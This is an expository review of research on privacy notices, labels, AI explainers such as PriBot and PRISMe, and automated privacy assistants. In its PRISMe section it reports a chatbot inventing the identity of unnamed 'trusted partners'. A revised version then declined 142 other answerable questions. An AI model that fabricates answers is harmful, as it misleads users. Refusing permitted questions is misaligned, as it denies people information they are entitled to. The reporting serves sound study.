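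In the first trial, people bought a T-shirt. Those who saw the ordinary checkout page, with a link to the shop's terms, answered 3.4 of the eight questions correctly. A question-and-answer summary on the page added 1.2 correct answers, the 36% improvement at the top of the team's range. Another group saw the full terms, unchanged, in a scrolling box on the same page, which added 0.9. Making the existing text visible therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement from the best redesign.

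The second trial measured how many people opened a shop's privacy policy. About 16% did so with an ordinary button, compared with 33% with a tag reading "5 min read". Even with the tag, two thirds of people did not open the policy, although they could have earned money by reading it. Quiz scores also rose, but they rose most with a message that attracted far fewer readers, which told people roughly that they control who they give their data to. Some of the differences in quiz scores were among people who had never opened the policy. The team could not explain this and thought it might be chance.

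In the third trial, people looked for pet insurance on a price-comparison site whose ordinary page showed a paragraph of key points about privacy. With the information already there, redesigning it achieved much less. Just-in-time notices, which appeared as people entered each detail, raised scores by 9%, or 0.3 of a question. Icons raised them by 7% but also lowered people's trust in the company, perhaps because one icon included a pound sign and made it clearer how the company earned money from data. A version that hid the key points under seven clickable headings did slightly worse than the ordinary paragraph, though the difference could be due to chance.

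The remaining trials showed every participant the whole text, and no redesign raised the overall score. The team added icons, boxes with choices and stories about a user called Sam to a social network's 1,900-word privacy policy. They also cut a mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700 and rewrote a room-rental site's terms so that a 13-year-old could follow them. The icons lowered scores by 8%, possibly because they cluttered an already dense page.

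In the phone contract trial, a table of key points at the top of the contract raised scores by 7% on the questions it covered and lowered them by 7% on the questions it did not. Overall, people with the table understood no more of the contract than people with the ordinary version, but they felt more confident that they understood it and trusted the company more. An AI explainer's summary could easily have the same effect, unless people go on to ask about what it leaves out.

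Simpler wording may have helped people with less schooling. Among 599 participants with no qualifications beyond the exams that English pupils take at 16, the plainer room-rental terms raised scores by 17%. But the team looked for this effect only after seeing the main results, and it disappeared when they included people with A-levels, the next qualification up. The effect therefore needs to be tested in another trial.

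### Labels for smart-home devices

Buyers of smart-home devices have little information about privacy and security before they buy. Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, interviewed 24 people who had bought such devices or wearables. Most had not thought about privacy or security beforehand. They began to worry later, after they saw a news report, a friend said something or the device behaved oddly. Those who had looked for information before buying said it was difficult or impossible to find.

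The researchers then showed the interviewees trial labels for a camera, a thermostat and a toothbrush. Almost all said the labels were easy to understand and would affect what they bought. These opinions don't measure how well people understood the labels, and the interviewees had already been discussing privacy for some time, which may have influenced their answers. In the researchers' survey of 200 people, respondents said privacy and security would influence their choice of a camera far more than their choice of a thermostat or toothbrush. But thermostat data can reveal when a house is empty, so people may skip the labels on the devices they understand least.

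Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 22 privacy and security experts what should go on the label and ended up with 47 items in two layers. The most important items would go on the box and the rest online, behind a link or QR code. Because experts do not always see risks as buyers do, the next step was to test the items with the public.

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, surveyed 1,371 Americans in January 2020. Each person imagined buying a smart speaker or smart light bulb, for themselves or as a gift, with the price and features they wanted. The box had a label with a single item, such as "sold to: third parties", followed by a plain explanation. Participants said how the item changed the risk they saw in the device and their willingness to buy it, then repeated this for two more items. The study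 covered 16 items, each in its most and least protective form.

People generally interpreted the label items as the experts had intended. Their sense of risk rose most when they learned that the company could sell their data or that the device had no access control, such as a password. They were most reassured to learn that the company shared no data or kept none in the cloud. The items changed people's sense of risk more than their willingness to buy. Lower perceived risk did not always make people more willing to buy, because some found a protective feature inconvenient.

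These results address a step that comprehension quizzes miss, judging what a data practice means for you. A few words on a box were enough for most people to judge correctly whether a practice raised or lowered their risk. The results could not show whether people judged the size of the risk correctly, and nobody knows the correct size. The researchers expected the effects to be smaller in a real shop, where the items would compete for attention with one another and with everything else on the box.

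The terms have to be clear, too. In 2023, other researchers repeated the method with 1,505 people, using Apple's App Store privacy labels. Many of the items again made people more wary, but participants had trouble with words such as "identifiers", "diagnostics", "track" and "linked". An AI explainer could help by letting people ask what a label means.

The United States chose a simpler label for the box, the US Cyber Trust Mark. It is a government logo for devices that meet security standards, with a QR code that links to the details. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for the voluntary program in March 2024. UL Solutions, the testing company that was to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025.

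*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* (2024) reports an experiment with 518 people who had bought connected devices. They saw labels at three levels of complexity, and some also received a short lesson on how to use them. Participants preferred the two more detailed labels, used them correctly, and were particularly interested in the privacy information on them. The lesson helped people understand what the QR code was for but had only a modest effect on whether they scanned it. Like other links, a QR code seems easy to ignore, and putting an AI explainer behind it would not change that.

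### The scrollytelling experiment

*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) is the most recent comparison of formats and one of the most careful. It applied scrollytelling, a technique from online journalism in which pictures change as the reader scrolls, to the privacy policies of OpenAI and TikTok. The full text stayed on the left of the screen. On the right, circles representing pieces of the user's data gathered into groups, moved to the company and then went out to advertisers, public authorities and others. As each step appeared, the program highlighted the matching clause in the policy. The story ended with a searchable, clickable chart, in which stripes marked data that the policy says the company "may" collect or share.

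Méndez and Such compared this format with four others: the plain policy, an interactive privacy label, the same label with a link to the policy, and the chart without the story. They recruited 600 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 454, after removing those who failed attention checks or seemed to be answering at random. Each participant saw one company's policy in one format, spent at least 90 seconds with it, and then marked four factual and four interpretive statements true or false. The test was open-book, and the instructions told participants to look up the answers.

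So everyone had to look, and the researchers had removed the least attentive participants. Under these conditions, the format made little difference. The middle column below gives the accuracy their statistical model predicted, and the last column corrects this for guessing, with a chance score of one half.

| Format | Predicted accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy label | 78.1% | 56% |
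| Privacy label with link to policy | 75.6% | 51% |
| Scrollytelling | 75.5% | 51% |
| Plain policy | 73.6% | 47% |
| Chart without the story | 72.7% | 45% |

Even with the best format, people knew only a little over half of the answers while they had the information in front of them.

The plain policy's position in this ranking is doubtful. In the same model, the odds of a correct answer were 19% higher with plain text than with scrollytelling (odds ratio 1.19, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.44, which just includes no difference). Yet the predicted accuracy was two points lower with plain text. The predicted accuracies are supposed to be averages over the same companies and types of question, and averaging in this way should not reverse the direction of an effect.

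The raw scores are consistent with the odds ratio. Plain text scored higher than scrollytelling in three of the four combinations of company and question type. The simple average of the four is 74.7% for plain text, 72.3% for scrollytelling and 75.9% for the label, which puts the label about one point ahead of plain text instead of four and a half. This experiment does not show convincingly that any of the new formats improved understanding much.

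The company made far more difference than the format. With plain text, people answered 61% of the items correctly for OpenAI and 88% for TikTok, although TikTok's policy is more than twice as long. Méndez and Such suggest that how clearly a company describes its practices may limit what any format can achieve. People may also have held correct beliefs about TikTok already, or the correct answers may have been easier to guess. A group that answered without seeing a policy would have settled this, as it did for Ebert and colleagues, but the study didn't include one.

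People did like the new formats better. On five-point scales, they rated plain text about 0.6 points lower than scrollytelling for engagement and 0.5 lower for clarity, and they found it more tiring. The new formats might lead more people to read a policy voluntarily, but the experiment did not test this. A few people distrusted the labels because they had to move the mouse over each box to see the details and felt that the company was hiding something. Producing the material was also slow, because an automatic tool missed much of the data sharing and the researchers had to identify every practice by hand, even though they covered only two policies.

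These conditions were far from ordinary life. Of the people whose label linked to the full policy, 90% opened it, compared with 2.5% of those who had a link in the fitness app.

### Whether format or attention matters more

Most of the gains in these experiments came from getting people to look at the text. Two comparisons are especially clear because they changed only where the text appeared. Moving the T-shirt shop's terms from a link to the page added 11 percentage points to the quiz score, and moving the fitness app's notice from a link to its own screen added 27. When people already had the text in front of them, redesigning it usually added between zero and five points.

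The main exception is the insurer's authorization form, where the rewritten versions did far better than the original when people read them carefully. Format can therefore matter a great deal to people who read the form, if the original is bad enough.

An AI explainer that people have to open themselves should be compared with a link. In these experiments, between 2.5% and 33% of people opened the links when they did not have to. An explainer that starts on its own should be compared with a short notice on its own screen. After reading such a notice for about eleven seconds, people correctly answered half of the questions about intrusive practices from memory. A conversation would take longer and ought to achieve more.

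The table gives the gains in percentage points of correct answers, not corrected for guessing. The quizzes differed in difficulty and in the number of options, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study and comparison | Exposure | Measure | Gain over plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues: label or other standard format instead of ordinary policy | Forced | Looking up facts | More accurate and faster |
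| Pearman and colleagues: rewritten form instead of original | Close to natural | Questions about the form | None reliable |
| Pearman and colleagues: the same forms, after careful rereading | Forced | Question on health privacy law | 27 to 34 |
| Ebert and colleagues: notice on its own screen instead of behind a link | Natural | Eight questions from memory | 27 |
| Ebert and colleagues: notice next to each feature instead of behind a link | Natural | Eight questions from memory | 13 |
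| Behavioural Insights Team: unchanged shop terms on the page instead of behind a link | Optional, with pay for correct answers | Eight multiple-choice questions | 11 |
| Behavioural Insights Team: question-and-answer summary instead of a link alone | Optional, with pay for correct answers | Eight multiple-choice questions | 15 |
| Behavioural Insights Team: just-in-time notices added to a paragraph of key points | Optional, with pay for correct answers | Eight multiple-choice questions | 4 |
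| Behavioural Insights Team: nine redesigns of full texts | Full text on screen, with pay for correct answers | Eight multiple-choice questions | None; one lost 3 |
| Méndez and Such: label instead of plain policy | Forced, at least 90 seconds | Eight true/false items, open-book | 4.5 predicted, 1 in raw scores |
| Méndez and Such: scrollytelling instead of plain policy | Forced, at least 90 seconds | Eight true/false items, open-book | 2 predicted, −2 in raw scores |

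## The case that a conversation can inform people where a document fails

Labels and short notices give every reader the same information in the same order. One reader of a smart speaker's label may want to know whether the device keeps recordings of a child's voice, and another may want to know whether an employer could get the recordings. The label covers each question only if its designers anticipated it.

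People who build AI explainers argue that a conversation informs people better than a document does. People can ask a question when it occurs to them and get an answer that is as simple or as technical as they like. The explainer can also ask them questions to check that they have understood, whereas a reader's misunderstanding of a document goes unnoticed.

People who make this argument agree with the sceptics that hardly anyone will read a 2,500-word policy, and they propose using a conversation to make reading it unnecessary. Their argument does little to answer Solove's point about aggregation.

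### From quoted passages to written answers

The idea dates back at least to 2016, when Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues proposed "conversational privacy bots" in a workshop paper, *PriBots*. They complained that companies present information in the order and detail that suit them, and that users have no way to reply. Their bot would open with a short summary when someone installed an app, invite questions, and stay available afterward. It would also change settings on request, which would make it partly a privacy assistant. They suggested using voice for connected devices without a screen.

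They expected the bot to be wrong sometimes. When its confidence was low, it would apologise and link to the full policy. A high confidence threshold would prevent more wrong answers but leave many questions unanswered.

Two years later the team had a working version, PriBot, described in *Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018). The team trained PriBot to recognise data practices using 115 privacy policies that law students had labelled passage by passage. Given a new policy, it estimated which practices each passage covered, did the same for the user's question, and returned the passages that matched best.

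Suppose someone asks "Who hears my recordings?" and the policy of an invented speaker company contains these sentences, several pages apart:

- "App developers receive the text of your request but no audio."
- "Trained staff review a small sample of voice interactions to improve our services."
- "We encrypt all recordings on their way to our servers."
- "We may share voice data with trusted partners."

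A keyword search would pick the sentence about encryption, the only one that contains the word "recordings". PriBot compared topics instead. Its score for each passage was

score = [Σ βᵢ × min(βᵢ, αᵢ) ÷ Σ βᵢ²] × c,

where βᵢ is how strongly the question concerns topic i, αᵢ is how strongly the passage does, and c is how certain the software is about the passage's subject. With invented values, let the question score 0.6 for sharing data with others and 0.3 for the company's own use of data. If the sentence about developers scores 0.7 and 0.1 on those topics, and c is 0.9, the result is (0.36 + 0.03) ÷ 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.78. The sentence about staff, with 0.1 and 0.6, gets 0.30, and the one about encryption gets zero. Someone who read only the top result would therefore learn about the developers and miss the people who actually listen.

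Harkous and colleagues tested PriBot on 120 questions that customers had put to companies on Twitter. It ranked a correct passage first for 68% of them, compared with 39% for a keyword search, and placed one in its top three for 82%. In a separate survey of 700 crowd workers, people found at least one of the top three passages relevant for 89% of the questions. Discarding every answer with a confidence score below 0.6 raised accuracy only from 68% to 70%.

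These tests measured whether PriBot found the right passage, which the user still had to make sense of. The public version covered more than 14,000 policies and showed short extracts from them, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Chat tool simplifies tricky online privacy policies*. PriBot's builders also collected data on how people used it, so users gave up a little privacy by asking it questions.

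Language models removed the need to show users the legal text. They can answer questions that users write themselves, combine several passages into one answer in new words, and explain it again if the user is lost. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of the field, lists only one earlier tool for summarising policies, PrivacyCheck, which extracted answers to ten fixed questions.

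### One question, step by step

PRISMe, a browser extension from Leipzig University, is a well-documented example of a current explainer. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) introduced it in a short paper, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, and gave a fuller account in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2026). An explainer built along these lines would handle "Who hears my recordings?" as follows:

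1. **Fetch the policy.** The program opens the company's web page and strips out the menus and code. PRISMe managed this for 67 of the 100 most visited sites in Germany. If the speaker company mentions its human reviewers only on a separate help page, the program has to fetch that page too.
2. **Split it.** The program cuts the text into passages that each deal with one subject. A bad cut can separate a rule from its exception, such as "unless you have turned this off".
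3. **Find the relevant passages.** Another model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. "Hears" can then match "review voice interactions". PRISMe's chat, in its later version, uses at most four passages and ignores any whose similarity to the question is below 0.5.
4. **Classify the practices.** Staff review is the company's own use of the data, while developers and partners are outsiders who receive it. Polisis has separate classifiers for this step, but a language model can do it while composing the answer.
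5. **Write the answer.** The model receives the question, the passages and instructions about length and difficulty. A good answer here would be that trained staff listen to a small sample of recordings, that app developers get the text of a request without the audio, and that "trusted partners" may receive voice data but the policy does not name them.
6. **Cite the source.** Each statement links to the sentence it came from, so that the person can check it.

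The "trusted partners" are the hardest part to get right. A participant in the PRISMe study asked who a company's trusted partners were, and the model made up an answer because the policy did not name them. PRISMe's chat gave the model the whole policy, since it did not yet search for passages, and also let the model draw on general knowledge.

After the study, Freiberger and colleagues added the search step and told the model to say so when the passages did not support an answer. They then replayed 339 of the participants' questions. The new version correctly declined to identify the trusted partners, but it also declined 142 other questions. In 43 of the 143 cases, the search had missed the relevant passage or the question required a view of the whole policy. For example, a user might reasonably ask "What should I worry about most?" about a smart speaker, but no single passage answers that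 question.

### PRISMe and its 22 users

PRISMe assesses a website's privacy policy before the user asks anything. When someone visits the site, a language model (GPT-4o in the study) chooses criteria that suit it, scores the policy on each from 1 to 5, and averages the scores. A smiley face at the edge of the page turns green, yellow or red depending on the average. Clicking the face opens a list of the policy's worst points, and from there the user can open a dashboard with a face for every criterion.

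Each criterion has a button that opens a chat. The chat suggests three questions, and users can also type or speak their own. They can choose the length of the answers (short, medium or long) and their level (beginner, basic or expert). Short answers took about two seconds and long ones about eight. The first assessment of a new site took about 20 seconds.

Freiberger and colleagues watched 22 people in Leipzig and Chemnitz use PRISMe for about half an hour each. Participants examined the policies of a news site and PayPal, chose among four online bookshops that charged the same price, and then tried sites of their own choice. All said they rarely or never read privacy policies. Each participant asked between 4 and 46 questions, for a total of 368.

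Participants liked PRISMe, which scored 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire where 68 to 70 is typical. All of them said the simplified language helped them understand. Some were puzzled when a green face came with a list of problems, which can happen because the face shows only the average. Several wanted links to the relevant parts of the policy. The researchers found problems in 60 of the 368 answers (16.3%), mostly omissions, vagueness or flattering language copied from the policy.

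The participants' questions support the builders' argument that people want different things. One participant asked how long YouTube keeps search queries, and another asked, "Did I already consent?" No policy can answer the second question, but a device maker's explainer could if it had access to the customer's account. Some participants asked almost only their own questions, while others relied on the suggested ones. Novices used the suggestions most, so for them the choice of suggestions may matter nearly as much as the quality of the answers.

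The study cannot show that PRISMe informs people better than a document. It had no comprehension test and no comparison group that used a policy or label, and people's opinion of their own understanding is a poor substitute for a test. In the British trial of mobile phone contracts, a summary table made people more confident but did not improve their overall scores. The PRISMe participants were also in a laboratory with privacy as their main task, and the researchers had shown them how the tool worked. They used it on websites, with the answers on a screen.

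### What medical research found about talking

Like smart-speaker companies, doctors who run clinical trials must obtain informed consent from people who often do not understand the forms they sign. Medical researchers have therefore compared conversations with written documents in randomised trials for decades, mostly with a human doing the explaining.

Flory and Emanuel reviewed these trials in 2004 and found that better forms and multimedia had achieved little. The most promising approach they found was extra time talking one-to-one with a member of the research team or a neutral educator. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues updated the evidence in 2013 in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, which covers 54 attempts to improve consent.

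The table shows their results for the three largest groups. The pooled effect is in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The last column is the median difference in raw scores across the trials that reported them.

| What the researchers added or changed | Attempts with a significant gain | Pooled effect | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended discussion | 3 of 6 | 0.53 or 1.03 | 10.5 |
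| Better consent form | 9 of 22 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Video, computer or audio | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (not significant) | 4 |

The pooled effect is much larger for better forms than for discussion, but these figures are hard to trust. Nishimura and colleagues give the effect of discussion as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in the main text. The effect they give for forms, 1.73 standard deviations, would be enormous, yet the typical form raised scores by three points. That effect also came mostly from simulations. In studies where people were deciding whether to join a real trial, it fell to 0.57 and was no longer statistically significant. The raw scores are probably the better guide, and they improved more with discussion.

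Six trials of discussion are still very few, and they tested different things. In the largest, 230 cancer patients received the usual information, and some also spoke by telephone with an oncology nurse. Those who did scored 83%, compared with 66% for the rest. This is encouraging for smart speakers because the nurse communicated by voice alone. However, the researchers arranged the conversation, so patients did not have to think of asking for it.

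The other results are less clear. One trial replaced individual counselling with a group discussion, and both groups scored 73%. In another, scores rose from 62% to 74%, but the "discussion" was a procedure to make sure doctors left nothing out, so the gain may have come from fuller information rather than the conversation. Extra conversation also usually takes extra time, so a fair test would give the comparison group just as long with the form.

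There is less evidence for checking what people have understood. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, older volunteers repeated a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong, and scored 89% instead of 69%, but they may just have learned the answers to that quiz. Two other trials of questions with feedback found no significant gain. More recently, people learned more about a chemotherapy trial from a digital consent form with a video and an interactive quiz than from a paper form, according to *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, though the quiz may not have caused the gain.

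### How far an AI explainer resembles a nurse

An AI explainer can do some of what the nurse did. It can take questions in any order, rephrase an answer and repeat it. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which argues for language models in medical consent, adds that they work in many languages and at any hour.

People may also find it easier to ask questions of a conversational agent than of another person. In 2009, Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow tested an animated character on a touch screen that talked people through a consent form for a genetic research project (*Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients*). One participant said she could make the character repeat something five times but would ask a person only once, "Because I wouldn't want to seem stupid."

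Bickmore and colleagues randomly assigned 29 people to the character, a human explainer or the form alone. All of them could consult the form during the test. Average scores were 42% with the character, 39% with the human and 26% with the form alone. The character followed a script, offered a menu of replies and repeated itself word for word, so guiding people through the form may help considerably even without real dialogue.

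Only people who read well benefited. The 13 participants with limited health literacy did equally badly in all three groups. A language model might help them more because it can reword an explanation, but the human explainers could do that too, and these participants still did no better. Each subgroup had only four to six people, so the result is weak evidence either way.

The character also made people more willing to sign. They rated their likelihood of signing at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 after talking to a human. Test scores were about the same in both cases, so better understanding does not explain the difference. A speaker company would welcome a similar increase in willingness from its own explainer.

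Other parts of a human discussion are harder to copy. A nurse can hear hesitation, knows things that are not in the form, and may know the patient. A spoken explainer that receives only a transcript would miss the hesitation, and one that works only from the policy cannot explain what the policy leaves out.

A good human explainer also asks the patient to show that they have understood. A language model can do this if its designers instruct it to. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from cancer-trial consent forms, and the questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. PRISMe, by contrast, suggested questions for people to ask but did not quiz them.

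### Recent trials of AI in medical consent

The closest recent evidence comes from Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 33 studies in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*. Most of these studies graded what a chatbot wrote, for accuracy or reading level. Only five put AI into the consent process itself, and three of those were randomised trials of ChatGPT:

- In Turkey, patients due for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either had the usual talk with a doctor or put their questions to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied.
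- In Canada, some men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the others, and their appointments were about three minutes shorter.
- In China, patients awaiting knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied with their preparation when ChatGPT was part of the consent process.

Only the Turkish result concerns what patients themselves understood. The Canadian doctors gave their impressions, and a patient who arrives with sensible questions may seem to understand more than he does. Lower anxiety in the Chinese trial could mean better understanding or just reassurance. Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they assessed, largely because patients and staff could not be kept from knowing who had used the AI.

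Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, published in October 2026, is more cautious. It found that the direct evidence on surgical consent consisted of simulations and document analyses, and that the studies of AI-written documents did not show that patients understood them better. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model made the text easier to read, but reviewers rated the rewritten description of the risks lower than the original.

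People facing an operation also have a strong reason to pay attention, and usually a doctor to correct their mistakes, whereas someone setting up a speaker has neither.

### The prediction

If the builders are right, people who use an AI explainer should understand a company's data practices better than people who spend the same time with its privacy policy or a good privacy label. The gain should appear on interpretive questions that people answer from memory, after the explainer is closed. If talking to software works as well as talking to a person, the medical trials suggest a gain of roughly ten percentage points over the document alone.

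To test whether the conversation itself helps, researchers could give a third group a printed copy of the answers given to someone else. If this group does as well as the people who had the conversation, the benefit comes from clearer writing, which a better document could provide. If the conversation itself helps, the third group should do worse, because the answers address another person's questions at another person's level. An explainer that checks understanding and corrects mistakes should do better than one that only answers questions.

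The prediction would be wrong if people learned as much from the label as from the explainer in the same time, or if the explainer made them more confident and more willing to accept the terms without raising their scores. The prediction applies only to people who use the explainer, so testing should start with an experiment that requires participants to use it.

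## The case for deciding on people's behalf instead of informing them

Even with a perfect AI explainer, people would have to ask about each device, weigh the answer, find the right setting, and start again when the company changed its terms. Some researchers conclude that explaining is the wrong goal. In the approach taken by the Personalized Privacy Assistant Project, which Norman Sadeh led at Carnegie Mellon University, software would learn what people prefer and make many of the choices for them. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, and Daniel Solove want the law to limit what companies do with data, largely regardless of what people have agreed to.

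### Predicting a setting from a few answers

Carnegie Mellon University's project on personalized privacy assistants began with phones. According to its final report, *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021), someone with 50 apps that each ask for three permissions has 150 settings to manage. But people's choices follow patterns, so a few answers can predict many of the others.

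The researchers collected the choices that Android users made on their own phones and sorted people with similar choices into seven groups. A new user answers three to five questions, with each answer determining the next question. The assistant then places the user in the best-fitting group and checks how that group's members treated each kind of app. If, to use invented figures, 34 of 40 members had refused to let social apps access their location, the assistant would recommend refusing. If the members had split 22 to 18, it would make no recommendation.

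Predictions improve when the assistant also knows why an app wants the data. Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) surveyed 994 Android users and found that separate settings for each purpose could make predictions more accurate while still leaving people with fewer decisions. The same probably applies to smart speakers, since someone may be happy for the company to use a recording to carry out a request but not to train its models.

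Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested the assistant with 72 people on their own phones (*Follow My Recommendations*, 2016). Of these, 49 used it and 23 did not (Spice, *It's Automatic*, 2016). The assistant made no recommendations to 22 of its users because their settings already matched its predictions. The other 27 received 249 recommendations and accepted 196 of them (78.7%). For the next six days, a daily message prompted them to review their settings, and they changed only ten of the settings they had accepted.

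These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the predictions were good. The assistant only recommended withdrawing permissions, so a person willing to tighten any setting would have accepted its recommendations even if it had predicted their preferences poorly. Nobody received generic recommendations for comparison. The participants had also modified their phones to gain full control of the software, which most people never do.

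Users could open an explanation of each recommendation, but they rarely did. Supporters of privacy assistants do not see this as a failure, because people ended up with settings they were content to keep without having to study anything first.

### How much people would hand over

For the same project, Colnago and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the Pittsburgh area about three possible assistants for connected devices. Carnegie Mellon University reports that 11 liked an assistant that told them about nearby devices, although almost all of them also wanted it to give them control. Most also liked one that recommended choices, but they preferred advice from outside sources, such as experts or friends, to predictions based on their own past behaviour. About a third rejected an assistant that would decide for them. One person expected to make the same choice nine times out of ten but to have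 "a very good reason" to choose differently the tenth time.

People may be more willing to let an assistant decide once they imagine how many decisions they would otherwise face. Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024), in *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, described the same three assistants to 1,126 people. When asked for a general ranking, 58% put the deciding assistant last and 23% put it first. The researchers then asked about specific situations in which devices in the person's own home or a friend's home requested data 5, 25 or 100 times a day. With 5 requests, the three assistants came first about equally often. With 25, 49% put the deciding assistant first, and with 100, 61% did.

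A hundred requests a day is roughly one every ten waking minutes, so people understandably prefer to delegate. It is less clear whether they would be happy with the results, because the participants were mostly young and were imagining the whole scenario, including devices that ask an assistant for permission, which few real devices do.

*Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports on focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users. Participants expected an assistant to save time and to resist manipulative consent requests. But the users also wanted it to seek their approval before acting, explain its decisions and let them overrule it. An assistant that seeks approval for everything still interrupts people, even if it saves them the thinking. One expert worried that people would come to depend on assistants so heavily that they could no longer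 realistically refuse to use one.

### Language models that make the choice

A language model can read a description of what someone wants and apply it to a new request, without sorting people into groups. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to write such a description. The participants then decided whether well-known phone apps should have access to their location, microphone, contacts and so on, and language models decided on the same requests.

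GPT-4o matched 66% of the individual decisions without the descriptions and 70% with them. People refused 56% of the requests, so a program that always refused would have matched 56%. Results also varied widely between people. With the descriptions, the model matched only 22% of one person's decisions but all of another's. The descriptions made the match worse for some people. Among the ten whose match fell most, some had contradicted their own descriptions, for instance by claiming to be relaxed about privacy and then making restrictive choices, while others had written balanced descriptions and made mixed choices.

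Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's reasons for 611 decisions on which the two had disagreed. Participants then sided with the model in 49% of these cases and against it in 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They were much more likely to accept the model's choice when it had been stricter than their own (60%) than when it had been more permissive (27%). Groschupp and colleagues could not tell whether the model was right in these cases or merely persuasive. Either way, many of the original choices were not firm preferences, and an assistant that copied them perfectly would reproduce decisions that people abandon after reading a short explanation.

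The model can also leave a decision to the person when its confidence is low. In one setting, it granted access only at full confidence and refused more readily. It handled 64% of requests on its own and never granted anything the person had refused, but in 30% of the decisions it made, it refused something the person had allowed. In a home, such a refusal could stop a doorbell from recognising the family, with no obvious cause. The researchers also point out that models may know less about one company's smart-home system than about Android.

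Newer designs are meant to divide the work between software and user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) proposes ARIEL, a system that reasons from a user's earlier decisions and asks the user when those decisions provide too little information. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that handles routine consent requests, passes unclear or risky ones to the user and makes its reasoning available for review. Freiberger also led the work on PRISMe, the browser extension that explains privacy policies, and now argues that many people with little time or motivation would prefer automation.

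One objection is that an assistant's guess is not the person's consent. The GDPR requires consent to be informed and unambiguous, and a program that infers agreement from what similar people chose has neither informed the person nor received any sign of agreement from them.

Supporters could reply that people often delegate decisions, for instance to a lawyer or a financial adviser. That is reasonable if the person understands what they have delegated. They would then need to understand one assistant instead of twenty devices, which is a much smaller task but still one of informed consent. The objection also applies mainly to accepting on someone's behalf. Refusing requires no consent, and a person can usually reverse a mistaken refusal, whereas a company may already have copied or sold data that an assistant released by mistake. An assistant that refuses by itself and asks before it accepts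 would avoid most of the problem, but it would interrupt people more often.

### Limits that do not depend on consent

A privacy assistant can choose only among the options a company offers, but Nissenbaum and Solove want to change what companies are allowed to offer.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to tell the patient's employer. The theory describes a flow by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A change in any of these can violate the setting's norms. Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a way to judge information flows and explain why some cause an outcry,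 not as a full definition of privacy.

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker about a rash and the company uses the question to choose advertisements. Under notice and choice, this is acceptable if the person accepted terms that allow it. Under contextual integrity, it depends on whether using a health question for advertising is appropriate. If that use departs from the established norm, the company must justify it by the purposes of the health setting, such as better care, and the person's acceptance of the terms is not enough.

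In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer policies cannot fix the notice-and-choice approach, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they deal with each company. She argues that norms specific to each setting should instead limit what companies collect, whom they share it with and on what conditions.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes keeping consent but giving it less power. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd described consent as moral magic that can turn a trespasser into a guest. Solove argues that most privacy consent is too close to fiction to have this effect, and should therefore give a company only "a very restricted and weak license to use data". Under his scheme, regulators could declare the consent invalid at any time, and the company would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting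 people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risk. A speaker company that kept transcripts for customers who had chosen not to save recordings might thwart their reasonable expectations, even if a menu disclosed the practice.

American lawmakers have considered duties of this kind. Brookings' *Hitting refresh on privacy policies* describes principles from Senate Democrats that would shift the burden from users to companies, whose duties would apply regardless of what people read or tick. But most of the bills it discusses still relied on notice and choice to some degree. In an invited response to Solove, the legal scholar Elvy (2024) discusses the limits of consent but also looks for ways to make it more meaningful.

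Fixed rules don't suit everyone, because people want different things. In another part of the Carnegie Mellon project, researchers asked people, as they went about their day, about cameras that might be analysing their faces where they were. Barely 20% would have agreed to facial recognition that measured employees' productivity, so a ban would suit most people but overrule about one in five. Many other uses had no such majority. Groschupp and colleagues found something similar with phone apps. Only four of the 15 requests that depended on personal taste got the same answer from more than three quarters of participants.

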